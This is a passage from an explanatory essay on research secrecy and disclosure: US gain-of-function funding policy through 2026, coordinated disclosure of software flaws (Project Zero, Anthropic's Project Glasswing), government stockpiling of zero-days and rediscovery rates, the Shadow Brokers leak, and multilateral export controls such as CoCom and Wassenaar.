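The government then moved its controls to earlier stages of research. A 2012 policy covered how federal agencies oversee the work they fund, and a 2014 policy set out duties for research institutions. In August 2014, *H5N1* (Ehrlich, 2014), a commentary by a retired Arizona judge, found no consensus on how to oversee such research. Later that year, after accidents at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments. In this debate, the term means experiments that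 could make a virus more harmful or more transmissible.

The funding pause lasted until 2017, when a new framework recommended how departments should review proposals involving potential pandemic viruses before funding them. In 2024 the White House's science office replaced the 2012, 2014 and 2017 policies with a single one. Under it, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) would ask researchers to flag projects that might fall into either of two risk categories. A review body at the researcher's institution would then decide whether each project did, and NIH would review its assessment.

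The US government had more influence over funding than over publication. Fouchier worked in the Netherlands, so it could not tell him what to publish, but it could decide whether to pay for his next experiment. Refusing a grant also avoids most of the constitutional problems of forbidding publication. If nobody does the experiment, nobody has to work out how to share only part of the result.

However, a funding agency has to judge the danger from a proposal alone, and the experiment may produce something nobody expected. Even with two finished papers, the board changed its mind about how dangerous they were. Funding rules also apply only to people who need that funder's money, so a company or a foreign government can still pay for work that the US government refuses to fund.

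### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to NIH's *News & Announcements*. That same week President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing OSTP to revise or replace it. Meanwhile, according to a University of Maine notice, NIH would end support for "dangerous gain-of-function research" by foreign entities in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for all other such research until there was a new policy.

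The order allowed 120 days for the new policy, but the government took more than a year. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July and became public on 28 July. It bans federal funding for research on a biological agent if the research meets two conditions. The research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more transmissible or changing which species it infects. It must also be capable of causing serious harm to society, for example by overwhelming hospitals.

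A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to one of those outcomes but is less likely to. An agency may fund it only after a new independent body has confirmed that it does not belong in the banned category. The classification depends on whether experts see a "substantial risk" or merely a "non-trivial likelihood", and the policy does not define either term numerically. The earlier rules relied more on lists of named pathogens and types of experiment. Lists are easier to apply, but a researcher can create something dangerous that is not on them.

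The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a critic of such research, welcomed the change. His *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* interprets it as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. That is reasonable for federally funded work, since both groups made a virus more transmissible between mammals. But the policy does not outlaw the experiments themselves, and the U.S. Government acknowledges in a footnote that it would need a new statute to stop all such work by American entities. Institutions that take federal money for life sciences must report privately funded work of this kind each year, while those that take none are only encouraged to adopt similar oversight.

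In the partisan blog post *Gain-of-Function Is Back*, Renz complains from the opposite direction that the 2025 order only suspended domestic research and that the new policy is a licensing system for continuing it. He is right about the order, but his description of the policy is misleading. The review body's task is to keep banned research out, and a researcher's safety plan cannot make banned work eligible.

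The ASM, a professional society for microbiologists, objects that the categories are too broad. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argues in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* for spending on safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on work that helps detect and treat disease. Better facilities would reduce accidents but would not address the fear of misuse that led the board to recommend redaction in 2011.

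The penalties give institutions a reason to be cautious. A researcher who finds that funded work may belong in the banned category must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. An institution that fails to recognise and report such work can lose its current grants and its eligibility for new ones for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* adds that false certifications could lead to claims under the law against defrauding the government. A university may therefore drop a borderline project that the reviewers would have allowed, and the public would probably never hear of it.

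By contrast, the policy only suggests that journals consider setting up review procedures and that editors consider looking more closely at papers on potentially dangerous work. It does not cover purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless a country or entity of concern is involved. It does apply to anyone who then seeks federal money to make such an agent in a laboratory. OSTP is to convene a group to monitor developments that involve both biology and artificial intelligence.

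### Where implementation stands

The suspension that began in May 2025 continued after the policy was published. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that the suspension ends once agencies have issued their guidance and the new review body exists. Agencies can then process the flagged projects under the new rules. The main deadlines below are counted from 20 July 2026.

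| Task | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies set up the independent review body | 90 days | 18 October 2026 |
| Agencies issue guidance to institutions | 120 days | 17 November 2026 |
| Officials list the countries and entities of concern | 120 days | 17 November 2026 |
| Institutions set up their own review bodies | 180 days | 16 January 2027 |

The policy's introduction gives agencies 180 days for the guidance, but its implementation section gives them 120. NIH uses the shorter period.

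In late November 2026, *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still placed the policy under future changes. It described the flagged projects as paused and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. It mentioned no NIH guidance under the policy and no working review body, though a university's list can lag behind the agencies. If the list was current, scientists whose projects NIH had flagged in 2025 had waited about a year and a half without learning whether their work was banned.

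## When should a software flaw be made public?

The flu board could not find a way to share the details of two experiments with everyone who needed them and no one else. Someone who finds a security flaw in a program has an easier problem, because the program's maker is usually the only one who can fix it. The finder can tell the maker in confidence and publish later, though people have argued for decades about how long the finder should wait.

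Whoever finds a flaw decides when to publish it, and the software's maker writes the fix, called a patch. Users are in danger from the day an attacker learns of the flaw until they install the patch. The maker bears only part of the harm from an attack, so it may prefer to have its programmers work on something else. Attackers can also study a patch to learn what it repaired, then attack users who have not installed it.

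### From vendor secrecy to deadlines

Software makers once expected people who found flaws to report them privately and keep quiet until a fix was ready, however long that took. In the 1990s, researchers who were tired of waiting began posting flaws on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, whether or not a fix existed, a practice called full disclosure. Its supporters' best argument was that users can't protect themselves against a flaw they don't know about. A company that knows of a flaw can switch off the affected feature, disconnect a server or watch it more closely. Supporters also argued that attackers often knew about the flaws already, and that some makers acted only under public scrutiny.

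Software makers replied that publication reveals the flaw to many attackers who would never have found it, while most users can only wait for the patch. Both arguments are sound, but for different users, because a bank with its own security staff can act on a warning and someone with a home computer mostly can't.

Coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell a software maker about a flaw before telling the public, is a compromise. In its older form, the maker also chose the publication date. Google's researchers worked that way for more than a decade, according to Project Zero (2019), the Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. The team therefore gave makers 90 days, after which it would publish even if there was no patch.

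Software makers disliked the rigid deadline. In 2015 Google published a flaw before Microsoft could patch it, and Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha" moment, according to Tech Brew. That February, Google's Project Zero began giving makers 14 extra days if they promised to release a fix in that time. It has since revised its schedule for publishing technical details several times.

| Rule in force from | When Project Zero publishes the details |
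|---|---|
| Before 2020 | When the maker releases a fix, or on day 90 if there is none |
| 2020 | On day 90, even if the maker fixed the flaw earlier |
| 2021 | 30 days after a fix, or on day 90 if there is none |
| 13 November 2026 | On day 90, fixed or not, with no extra days |
| 2 February 2027 | On day 60, fixed or not |
| 3 January 2028 | On day 30, fixed or not |

Sophos reported that the 2020 rule was meant to stop makers from rushing out poor patches. In 2021 the team wanted users to have time to install a patch before the details were published. Willis (2021) listed the team's goals as faster patches, more thorough patches and quicker installation. The team expected to shorten both periods slightly in 2022, according to TechRadar, but kept them until November 2026.

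A maker's patch may also have to pass through other companies. If a chip supplier fixes a flaw in its software, a phone maker still has to build the fix into its own update. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero would report a flaw and, within about a week, say publicly that it had done so. It would keep the technical details private, but the phone maker would know to ask its supplier for a fix.

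### Did deadlines make patches faster?

Between February 2015 and July 2025, Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws that software makers had fixed or the team had published. Makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the 14-day extension. The team published the remaining 60, about 3 per cent, without a patch.

Schoen (2022) looked more closely at the 376 flaws the team reported from 2019 to 2021. The average time to a fix fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021. Over the three years, the programmers of the Linux operating system took 25 days on average and Microsoft took 83. Schoen attributes Microsoft's longer time partly to its monthly update schedule. The samples were small, and the researchers changed which products they studied, so the drop may not mean that every maker got faster.

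These figures have no comparison group. Schoen warns that makers may treat Project Zero's reports unusually well because they trust the team and know it will publish. Deadlines are meant to work through fear of publication, so that part of the effect is evidence for them. But the team admits that some makers fixed the flaws it reported at the expense of flaws reported without a deadline, so some of the gain for one group of users may have been a loss for another.

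Unlike Project Zero's figures, research by the economist Ashish Arora and colleagues includes a comparison. Using records of when software makers learned of flaws and when they released patches, the researchers found that makers patched faster once a flaw was public. In related work with honeypots, which are decoy computers that record attacks, they found that patching a previously secret flaw set off a burst of attacks. Publication seems to speed up makers, as the supporters of full disclosure said it would, but it may expose users who are slow to install the patch to more attacks.

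Project Zero argues that publishing a few unpatched flaws hardly helps attackers. Its reports usually describe one step of an attack that needs several, and anyone skilled enough to supply the other steps could probably find a different flaw. The team gives no figures to support this. The argument also depends on how much work it takes to turn a report into an attack, and AI has been reducing that work.

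### How the deadline shifts exposure

Suppose a maker can write a patch in 45 days if it hurries, but otherwise takes as long as the deadline allows. Users install the patch ten days after its release. Attackers learn of the flaw when the finder publishes it or the maker releases the patch, unless they find it sooner. The last three columns show how many days attackers know of the flaw while users are unprotected.

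| Deadline | Patch released | Attackers knew from the start | Attackers find it on day 50 | Attackers never find it themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Day 90 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 60 days | Day 60 | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| 30 days | Day 45 | 55 | 25 | 25 |

Cutting the deadline from 90 days to 60 does users no harm here, because the maker can meet it. Cutting it to 30 leaves 15 days in which the flaw is public and no patch exists. Let *q* be the chance that attackers knew of the flaw from the start, and suppose that otherwise they do not find it before it is published. The expected exposure is 10 + 60*q* days with a 60-day deadline and 25 + 30*q* days with a 30-day one. The two are equal when *q* is one half, so the shorter deadline is better only if attackers are more likely than not to know of the flaw already.

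If the maker learned to patch in 30 days, users would be safe by day 40, and the shorter deadline would be at least as good in every column. A short deadline therefore helps most when it makes the maker patch faster, and does the most harm when the maker can't.

The table counts every day equally, which makes the 30-day deadline look better than it is. Before publication, perhaps one attacker knows of the flaw and uses it sparingly, such as a government that keeps flaws secret for spying, but after publication anyone can try to exploit it.

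Real patches also involve delays that the table omits. In open-source software, a repair often appears in the public code, where attackers can read it, before users receive an update containing it. Schoen found that programmers working on Google's Chrome browser took about 5 days to publish a repair and another 25 to release it to users. Those working on WebKit, the engine behind every browser on Apple's phones at the time, took 12 days to publish a repair and another 61 to release it.

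### Why this kind of secrecy lasted

Coordinated disclosure requires much less of researchers than most other attempts at secrecy. The person who finds a flaw keeps it private for a few months, which gives the software's maker time to fix it. Nuclear physicists in 1939 could not protect anyone from a bomb by delaying a paper. The finder of a software flaw can also publish later and take the credit, which Szilard's colleagues feared losing.

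Very few people need to know about a software flaw before it is made public. Project Zero normally refuses to give its reports to other affected organisations, because it found that wider sharing increased the risk of leaks and slowed down patches. It also doesn't need the software maker's consent to set a deadline. A maker that ignores a report can't stop the finder from publishing, whereas a single refusal from Paris ended Szilard's plan to keep fission research secret.

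The scheme works less well when a fix is hard to make, as with flaws in the design of computer processors, which can't be replaced over the internet. Project Zero had extended its deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, but one of them covered the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which it kept private for 216 days.

### Project Glasswing and bulk discovery

Anyone who sets a deadline also assumes that the maker can handle the reports it gets. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The aim was to give defenders a head start, and Anthropic withheld the model from the public because attackers could use it too. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners and says that the company committed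 up to $100 million in usage credits.

Anthropic applied coordinated disclosure to a model that finds software flaws by giving it to software makers before the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

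Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the project once they met Anthropic's security requirements. It also acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools. Everyone else depended on the partners to fix shared software and pass on what they learned. Financial regulators privately objected to keeping findings inside the group, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, and Anthropic later let partners share them. Early access can also end abruptly, as it did for a related model, Mythos 5, under the June export directive.

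Outsiders had trouble checking Anthropic's claims because the company could not describe unpatched flaws without exposing users. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic just says "trust us". He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic cites outside tests in which Mythos came first, including one by the UK's AI Security Institute, but several of these measured how well a model carries out attacks rather than how well it finds flaws.

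Anthropic now publishes a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. The hash reveals nothing useful about the flaw, but when the details are published, anyone can check that they match it. This prevents Anthropic from quietly changing a finding later, though the hash doesn't show how serious the flaw was.

### Can patching keep pace?

Anthropic has also used its models to look for flaws in open-source programs, many of which are maintained by volunteers. By 2 November 2026 the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, according to Anthropic's public dashboard. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94 per cent of them real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers and knew of patches for 629 of those, about one in eight.

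That fraction understates what maintainers will eventually fix. Some reports were only days old, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some of those may be false alarms. But nearly 33,000 possible flaws had not reached a maintainer. Human review limits how many Anthropic can report, and some maintainers asked it in May to slow down. Another model may find the same flaws in the meantime.

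Anthropic also did not always keep to its own deadline. The security company VulnCheck noticed ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit without appearing on the dashboard. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledged that the company had left some serious flaws unpublished for more than 90 days, and gave the maintainers another 30 days. Publishing the flaws on time could have endangered users, but maintainers have less reason to hurry if they expect an extension.

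The same announcement shortened the deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, for reports made from 1 January 2027. Anthropic said that different people were independently finding the same flaws more often, and that AI could now help write patches. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* still allows 14 more days for a maintainer who is making progress, and commits Anthropic to agreeing on a pace with a project before sending it many reports.

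Project Zero had announced its own shorter deadlines three days earlier. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one. Attackers can also use AI to turn a patch into an attack almost at once, so she sees little point in withholding the details for another month. Until 2028, though, a maker that fixes a flaw in ten days will get a longer quiet period than the 30 days it had under the old rule.

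Makers told the team that a sudden change would expose users while makers were still improving their procedures. They said they might also fix the flaws it reported ahead of worse ones, or give up on deadlines they could not meet. The team responded by phasing in the change. Silvanovich rejects different deadlines for different levels of severity, since attackers are just as likely to find a minor flaw as a serious one. That is true, but a serious flaw does more damage, and a maker with too many reports has to choose which flaws to fix first. Anthropic's two deadlines help somewhat with that choice. The disagreement matters less for Project Zero because it says it reports only substantial flaws.

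OpenAI's approach is closer to the system that Google's researchers abandoned. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no strict timetable. OpenAI usually waits for the maker's consent before publishing a flaw, but may publish without it if the maker is unlikely to act. This puts less pressure on overloaded volunteers, but also on makers that could fix a flaw and don't want to.

Whether makers can meet a 30-day deadline is disputed. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects maintainers to "burn out and give up". It also quotes Silvanovich's reply that volunteer projects had taken under 30 days to fix every flaw Project Zero reported to them in 2026, except one that took 31. Her figures are encouraging, but they cover only carefully written reports from a single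 team. By VulnCheck's count, the number of flaws discovered worldwide in 2026 had already reached 100,000, more than double the total for 2025.

Companies that fix their own code seem better able to keep up with newly found flaws. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used one of its public models to patch over 2,100 flaws. For now, flaws in open-source software are being found faster than they are fixed. Volunteers have less time and often no budget, and someone still has to check any patch an AI model writes.

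### Shevlane and Dafoe's warning

One of the Brown students who copied GPT-2 criticised OpenAI for delaying publication by several months, pointing out that software researchers often wait only about a month. But a month may be enough to protect software users but not other people. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication protects people only if a good defence exists and is easy enough to spread. They think AI research will meet these conditions less often than software research, because social habits are harder to change than software.

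Shevlane and Dafoe apply this to the claim that publishing an AI model helps people detect its misuse. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, partly to help build defences. When they used a detector to filter out the fakes it could recognise, the rest were harder to detect. A detector that anyone can use therefore also helps people who want to evade it. Detecting faked voices on the telephone might require monitoring everyone's calls. Supporters of full disclosure also argue that it lets users decide for themselves, but Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that this applies to AI, since a warning doesn't empower users who can do nothing about the problem.

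The precedent for disclosing software flaws fits Mythos better than it fit GPT-2, because software makers can patch the flaws Mythos finds. But anyone with the model can keep looking for new flaws after those are patched. There is also no clear point, like the release of a patch, at which it becomes safe to give everyone the model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so defenders could lose their head start before they finish patching.

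## What happens when governments keep software flaws secret?

Researchers who follow coordinated disclosure keep a flaw secret until the software's maker can fix it, but intelligence agencies sometimes keep flaws secret so that they won't be fixed. A flaw the maker doesn't know about is called a zero-day. An agency that has one may be able to break into a target's computer even if the target installs every update. But everyone else who runs the software, including the agency's own government, is open to attack by anyone else who finds the flaw.

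Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended keeping some flaws secret in 2017. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), he thought the government had a duty to weigh the risks and benefits of each flaw. Some could help the government against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked".

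### How the United States decides

American officials decide whether to keep a software flaw secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the competing interests of different agencies. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the process dated from the Obama administration, and that the Trump administration first explained it to the public on 15 November 2017 by releasing a charter.

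Under the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), officials should tell a product's maker about a flaw unless they can show an "overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. They consider how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, and how likely attackers are to find or learn of the flaw. They also consider whether the maker would issue a patch and whether users would install it.

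They weigh all this against how useful the flaw is for spying or investigations, and whether the agency could get the same information without it. They also have to consider how the government's relations with companies and other countries could be affected if its knowledge of the flaw came out.

These considerations are hard to compare, and security specialists Dave Aitel and Matt Tait have argued that the process is "ill-equipped" to resolve them. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, which quotes them, points out that the decision depends heavily on the chance that somebody else will find the same flaw, known as independent rediscovery. If rediscovery is rare enough, officials acting in good faith would almost never vote to tell the software's maker.

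Suppose keeping a flaw secret for another year is worth *V* to an agency, an enemy has a chance *p* of finding it in that year, and the resulting attack would do harm *H*. Keeping the flaw secret makes sense only if *V* is greater than *pH*. In 2017, researchers published estimates of 5.76 per cent and 21.9 per cent for how often people rediscover flaws. If *p* is the lower figure, the agency can justify keeping a flaw whose misuse would do up to about 17 times as much harm as the flaw is worth. The limit falls to between four and five times with the higher figure.

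### RAND's private collection

The lower estimate comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits, working programs that take advantage of a flaw. The exploits spanned 2002 to 2016 and came from a private group that RAND called BUSBY. The Benton Institute's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many Years* describes the source as a company that sells to governments, among other customers. It adds that some experts think the US government holds about the same number of zero-days.

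Ablon and Bogart checked which of the underlying flaws other people had since found and made public. To imitate an agency that clears out its stock once a year, they divided the period into 365-day intervals and removed the flaws that had become public in each before starting the next. The median share of the stock made public per interval was 5.76 per cent. With 90-day intervals it was 0.87 per cent, and over the whole 14 years about 40 per cent became public. Because the share depends so much on the period, people on either side of the debate can choose a figure that suits them if they don't have to state the period it covers.

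They also estimated that an exploit lasts an average of 6.9 years before its flaw becomes public, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart found no statistically significant predictor of how long an exploit would last among characteristics such as the type of flaw or the operating system, though with so few exploits they could easily have missed one. Officials who have to judge flaws one at a time therefore have little basis for saying that a particular flaw is safe to keep.

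The yearly figure and the survival figures don't match well. At 5.76 per cent a year, a stock would take almost five years to lose a quarter of its flaws, but the survival figures give a year and a half. The average life of 6.9 years comes from a model with a constant risk of discovery, in which about 13.5 per cent of flaws become public each year. The gap is partly due to the two calculations using different exploits. For the survival figures, Ablon and Bogart kept 127 exploits and left out, among others, those whose flaws had disappeared when programmers rewrote the code and those whose status was uncertain. The yearly figure is also a median across intervals, so a few bad years barely affect it. An agency that relied on 5.76 per cent alone would probably underestimate how quickly its flaws become public.

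### Duplicate reports to software makers

The higher estimate comes from public records. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris collected 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted how many at least two separate parties had reported.

| Software | Flaws | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox browser | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
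| Android phones | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL encryption library | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

In Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. After three months, the rediscovery rate was 9.5 per cent for Chrome and 20.2 per cent for Android, far above RAND's 0.87 per cent.

These figures replaced higher ones from July 2017, when the first version of the study covered more than 4,300 flaws and put the rediscovery rate at 15 to 20 per cent within a year, according to the security site Naked Security. Herr and his co-authors corrected the count in October after discovering that many of Chrome's "duplicates" were repeat reports by Google's own automatic testing software or by the same person. They also dropped their suggestion that rediscovery of American secrets might account for up to a third of the zero-days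 detected in use each year. They had reached that figure by combining their rates with an estimate of the NSA's stock, but in the revised version they accepted that nobody outside government knows enough about the stock to support it.

### Why the estimates differ

RAND's exploits were finished tools built for sale, and the flaws they used may have been harder to find than most. Herr's team counted any serious flaw that people reported to a software maker, whether or not an agency would have wanted it. Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward schemes for finding flaws, suggest that the choice of flaws affects the rediscovery rate. People rediscovered 16.9 per cent of the most severe flaws reported through Bugcrowd, but 28.1 and 25.8 per cent of those in the next two grades of severity.

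On the other hand, Herr and colleagues probably missed many rediscoveries. They could count only reports made before a patch came out, since hardly anyone reports a flaw that the maker has already fixed. The records are also incomplete. In 2014 a Google researcher and a Finnish company found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other. The flaw had gone unnoticed for years, and OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher with finding it.

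Neither study measures how often other states or criminals find the same flaws and keep them secret, though these rediscoveries should worry a government most. RAND compared a private stock only with public disclosures. Ablon and Bogart acknowledge this limit and say that the overlap between two secret stocks could be higher or lower. Rival agencies may use similar methods and want access to the same products, which would increase the overlap. But an agency that already has a few ways into a product may stop looking for more, which would reduce it.

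Most of the rediscoveries in these studies made users safer, because an outsider reported the flaw and the maker could then fix it. Neither dataset would include the harmful kind, in which an enemy finds the flaw and tells nobody. Using these rates for *p* means assuming that enemies find flaws about as often as people who report them do.

### A stockpile of 100 flaws

Suppose an agency holds 100 secret flaws and adds none, and every year other people find the same percentage of those still secret. The table shows how many flaws they would have found, treating each estimate as a yearly rate.

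| Yearly rate | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76% (RAND's median) | 6 | 16 | 26 |
| 12.7% (Herr, all software) | 13 | 33 | 49 |
| 21.9% (Herr, Android) | 22 | 52 | 71 |

At the low rate, each flaw has a 94 per cent chance of staying secret for the year, but an official who approves keeping all 100 should expect other people to discover about six and can't tell which. At the highest rate, other people would know of more than half the stock within three years. Herr told CyberScoop that with rediscovery this common, agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine each one more aggressively.

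Supporters of stockpiling can still argue that disclosure achieves little. If software contains many flaws, fixing one leaves attackers plenty of others, and if flaws are scarce and hard to find, nobody else is likely to find the one the agency has. Ablon and Bogart describe both possibilities and note that either could justify keeping a stock. But fixing a flaw still slows down an attacker who was using it, because the attacker has to find another and build a new exploit. Building the exploit took BUSBY's developers a median of 22 days after they had found the flaw. Even a low chance of rediscovery may be too high if the flaw is in software that hospitals and power companies run.

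### The Shadow Brokers

The best-known failure of an American stockpile was the exposure of NSA hacking tools, which had little to do with rediscovery. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began posting tools it had obtained from the agency. In March 2017 Microsoft patched a Windows flaw that one of the NSA's tools exploited. The group published that tool, along with several others, in April.

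In May, attackers used the Windows flaw to spread WannaCry, a program that locked the files on infected computers and demanded payment. NotPetya followed in June. The security company Flashpoint (2017) singled out both attacks because they were destructive and spread quickly through the flaw.

The NSA may have judged the risk of rediscovery quite well. Herr and his co-authors report that only one of five serious flaws in the leak (20 per cent) had previously been found in use and patched. As far as outsiders can tell, the other four were still secret when the NSA lost them. Herr and his co-authors warn against reading much into the 20 per cent figure, since nobody outside the agency knows what share of its stock the five flaws represent.

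Theft differs from rediscovery because it exposes the flaws all at once. At RAND's rate, the agency holding 100 flaws loses about six a year to rediscovery, scattered across different products. If there is also a 6 per cent chance each year that someone steals the entire collection, the agency loses another six a year on average. But in most years it loses none to theft, and in a bad year it loses all of them, so many makers have to write patches at the same time. Officials who review flaws one by one can easily underestimate this risk, because each added flaw hardly changes the chance of a theft but increases what a thief would get.

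A thief also gets more than someone who rediscovers a flaw. The NSA had already turned the flaws it knew about into working tools, so people who could never have written those tools could use them as soon as they were published. RAND's figures don't cover this danger. The exploit developers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed did not believe that leaks had exposed any of the flaws they exploited, but they didn't know what their customers did with the exploits.

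Once the first tools appeared in August 2016, the NSA had reason to fear that the group had others. How rarely researchers independently found the same flaws no longer mattered much. The agency's best remaining option was to quickly tell the software's maker about any flaw the group might have, while there was still time to write a patch and get people to install it.

Windows users had about two months to install Microsoft's patch before WannaCry, and many had not done so. Some were careless, but others had reasons to wait. Ablon and Bogart note that an update can interrupt a company's business, and that industrial control systems often have to run old software. A government that plans to keep a flaw secret until there is trouble, and then tell the maker, is relying on a patch that some users will install months late or never.

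It is hard to say how much of the damage to blame on the NSA's secrecy. If Microsoft had learned of the flaw a year earlier, users who take a few months to update would have been safe from WannaCry, but those who never update would still have been vulnerable. NotPetya could also spread through a company's network without the flaw, so an earlier patch would have prevented only part of its damage.

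The leak led the government to publish its criteria for keeping flaws secret. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) describes the charter as a response to demands for openness that grew after the Shadow Brokers appeared. But publishing the criteria doesn't make the flaws that officials keep any harder to steal.

### Reporting to the state, and AI

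A 2021 Chinese rule requires companies that make network products to report flaws in those products to the government. Unlike the American process, which covers flaws that the government itself knows about, the rule also brings in flaws that private researchers have found and reported to makers. Officials can learn of these flaws before a patch exists, which gives them an opportunity to use them for spying, though the rule doesn't prove that they do. The rule also complicates the American decision about whether to disclose a flaw, because telling a company that is subject to it may mean telling the Chinese government too.

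Both studies of rediscovery also predate the AI models that now find flaws in bulk. Anthropic said in November 2026 that duplicate finds were becoming more common, but this is one company's observation rather than a yearly rate, so it can't go in the table with the 2017 estimates. Still, we have good reason to expect an increase. Ablon and Bogart pointed out that even deeply buried flaws could be found repeatedly if many researchers searched in the same way, and researchers who use the same few models probably do.

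AI could also make a secret flaw less valuable to the agency that holds it by making a replacement easier to find. In the rule above, *V* would fall and *p* would rise, and both changes favour telling the maker. An agency could check whether *p* is rising, without revealing anything, by counting how many of the flaws it holds are fixed in public patches each quarter. The count would miss any flaw that a rival had found and kept secret.

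## When do export controls among many countries work?

Export restrictions are less effective when another country sells equivalent goods, a problem called foreign availability. The buyer may pay more or wait longer, but it still gets the goods, and the domestic company loses the sale. Similarly, an agency that keeps a software flaw secret loses its advantage when a rival finds the same flaw.

In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American maker of machine tools, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, recounts that American officials refused at first because the presses could help Soviet aircraft factories, then relented because France already supplied the Soviet Union with similar ones. America's allies also had to consent, and they refused, even though the Soviet Union was already getting such presses from France.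 France had never sought the allies' consent for its own sales and would not admit to them, so officially there was no foreign supplier.

A government can avoid this result if its companies are the only ones that make the product. In the 1970s American companies came close to being the only makers of some kinds of computer. The United States tried to extend its control by requiring foreign companies to get an American licence before they resold American goods, which allies resented as interference. A government without such a monopoly has to persuade the other suppliers to refuse too.

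### A veto over sales or a veto over rules

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to limit what they sold to Communist countries. It kept lists of arms, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses. Members agreed not to sell items in the strictest industrial category unless all other members consented, and their representatives met every week in Paris to consider requests for exceptions.

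American money held CoCom together at first. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for Congress, the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid in 1949, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe. Under a 1951 law, countries that sold embargoed goods could lose American aid. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, but CoCom lasted until 1994. West German and French officials told the study's researchers that they still found it useful, although they disliked how the Americans ran it. The allies must therefore have wanted some controls for their own reasons.

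Nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975, a year after India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996 and covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its founders wanted to open the high-technology market to Russia, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, and Russia joined.

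| | CoCom | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1949–1994 | Since 1975 | Since 1996 |
| Members | The United States and its allies, 17 by the end | Nuclear exporters, including Russia and China but not India | 42 countries, including Russia and India but not China |
| Who must agree to change the lists | Every member | Every member | Every member |
| Who must agree to a sale of a listed item | Every member, for the strictest category | The exporting country | The exporting country |

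None of these groups is based on a treaty. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes the rules of today's groups as politically but not legally binding, and each member applies them through its own laws.

Under CoCom, a member that wanted strict controls could block another member's sale by withholding its consent. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement also have a veto, but over what goes on the control list. A member that wants loose controls can therefore keep a product off the list, and nobody can stop a member from selling a product that is on it.

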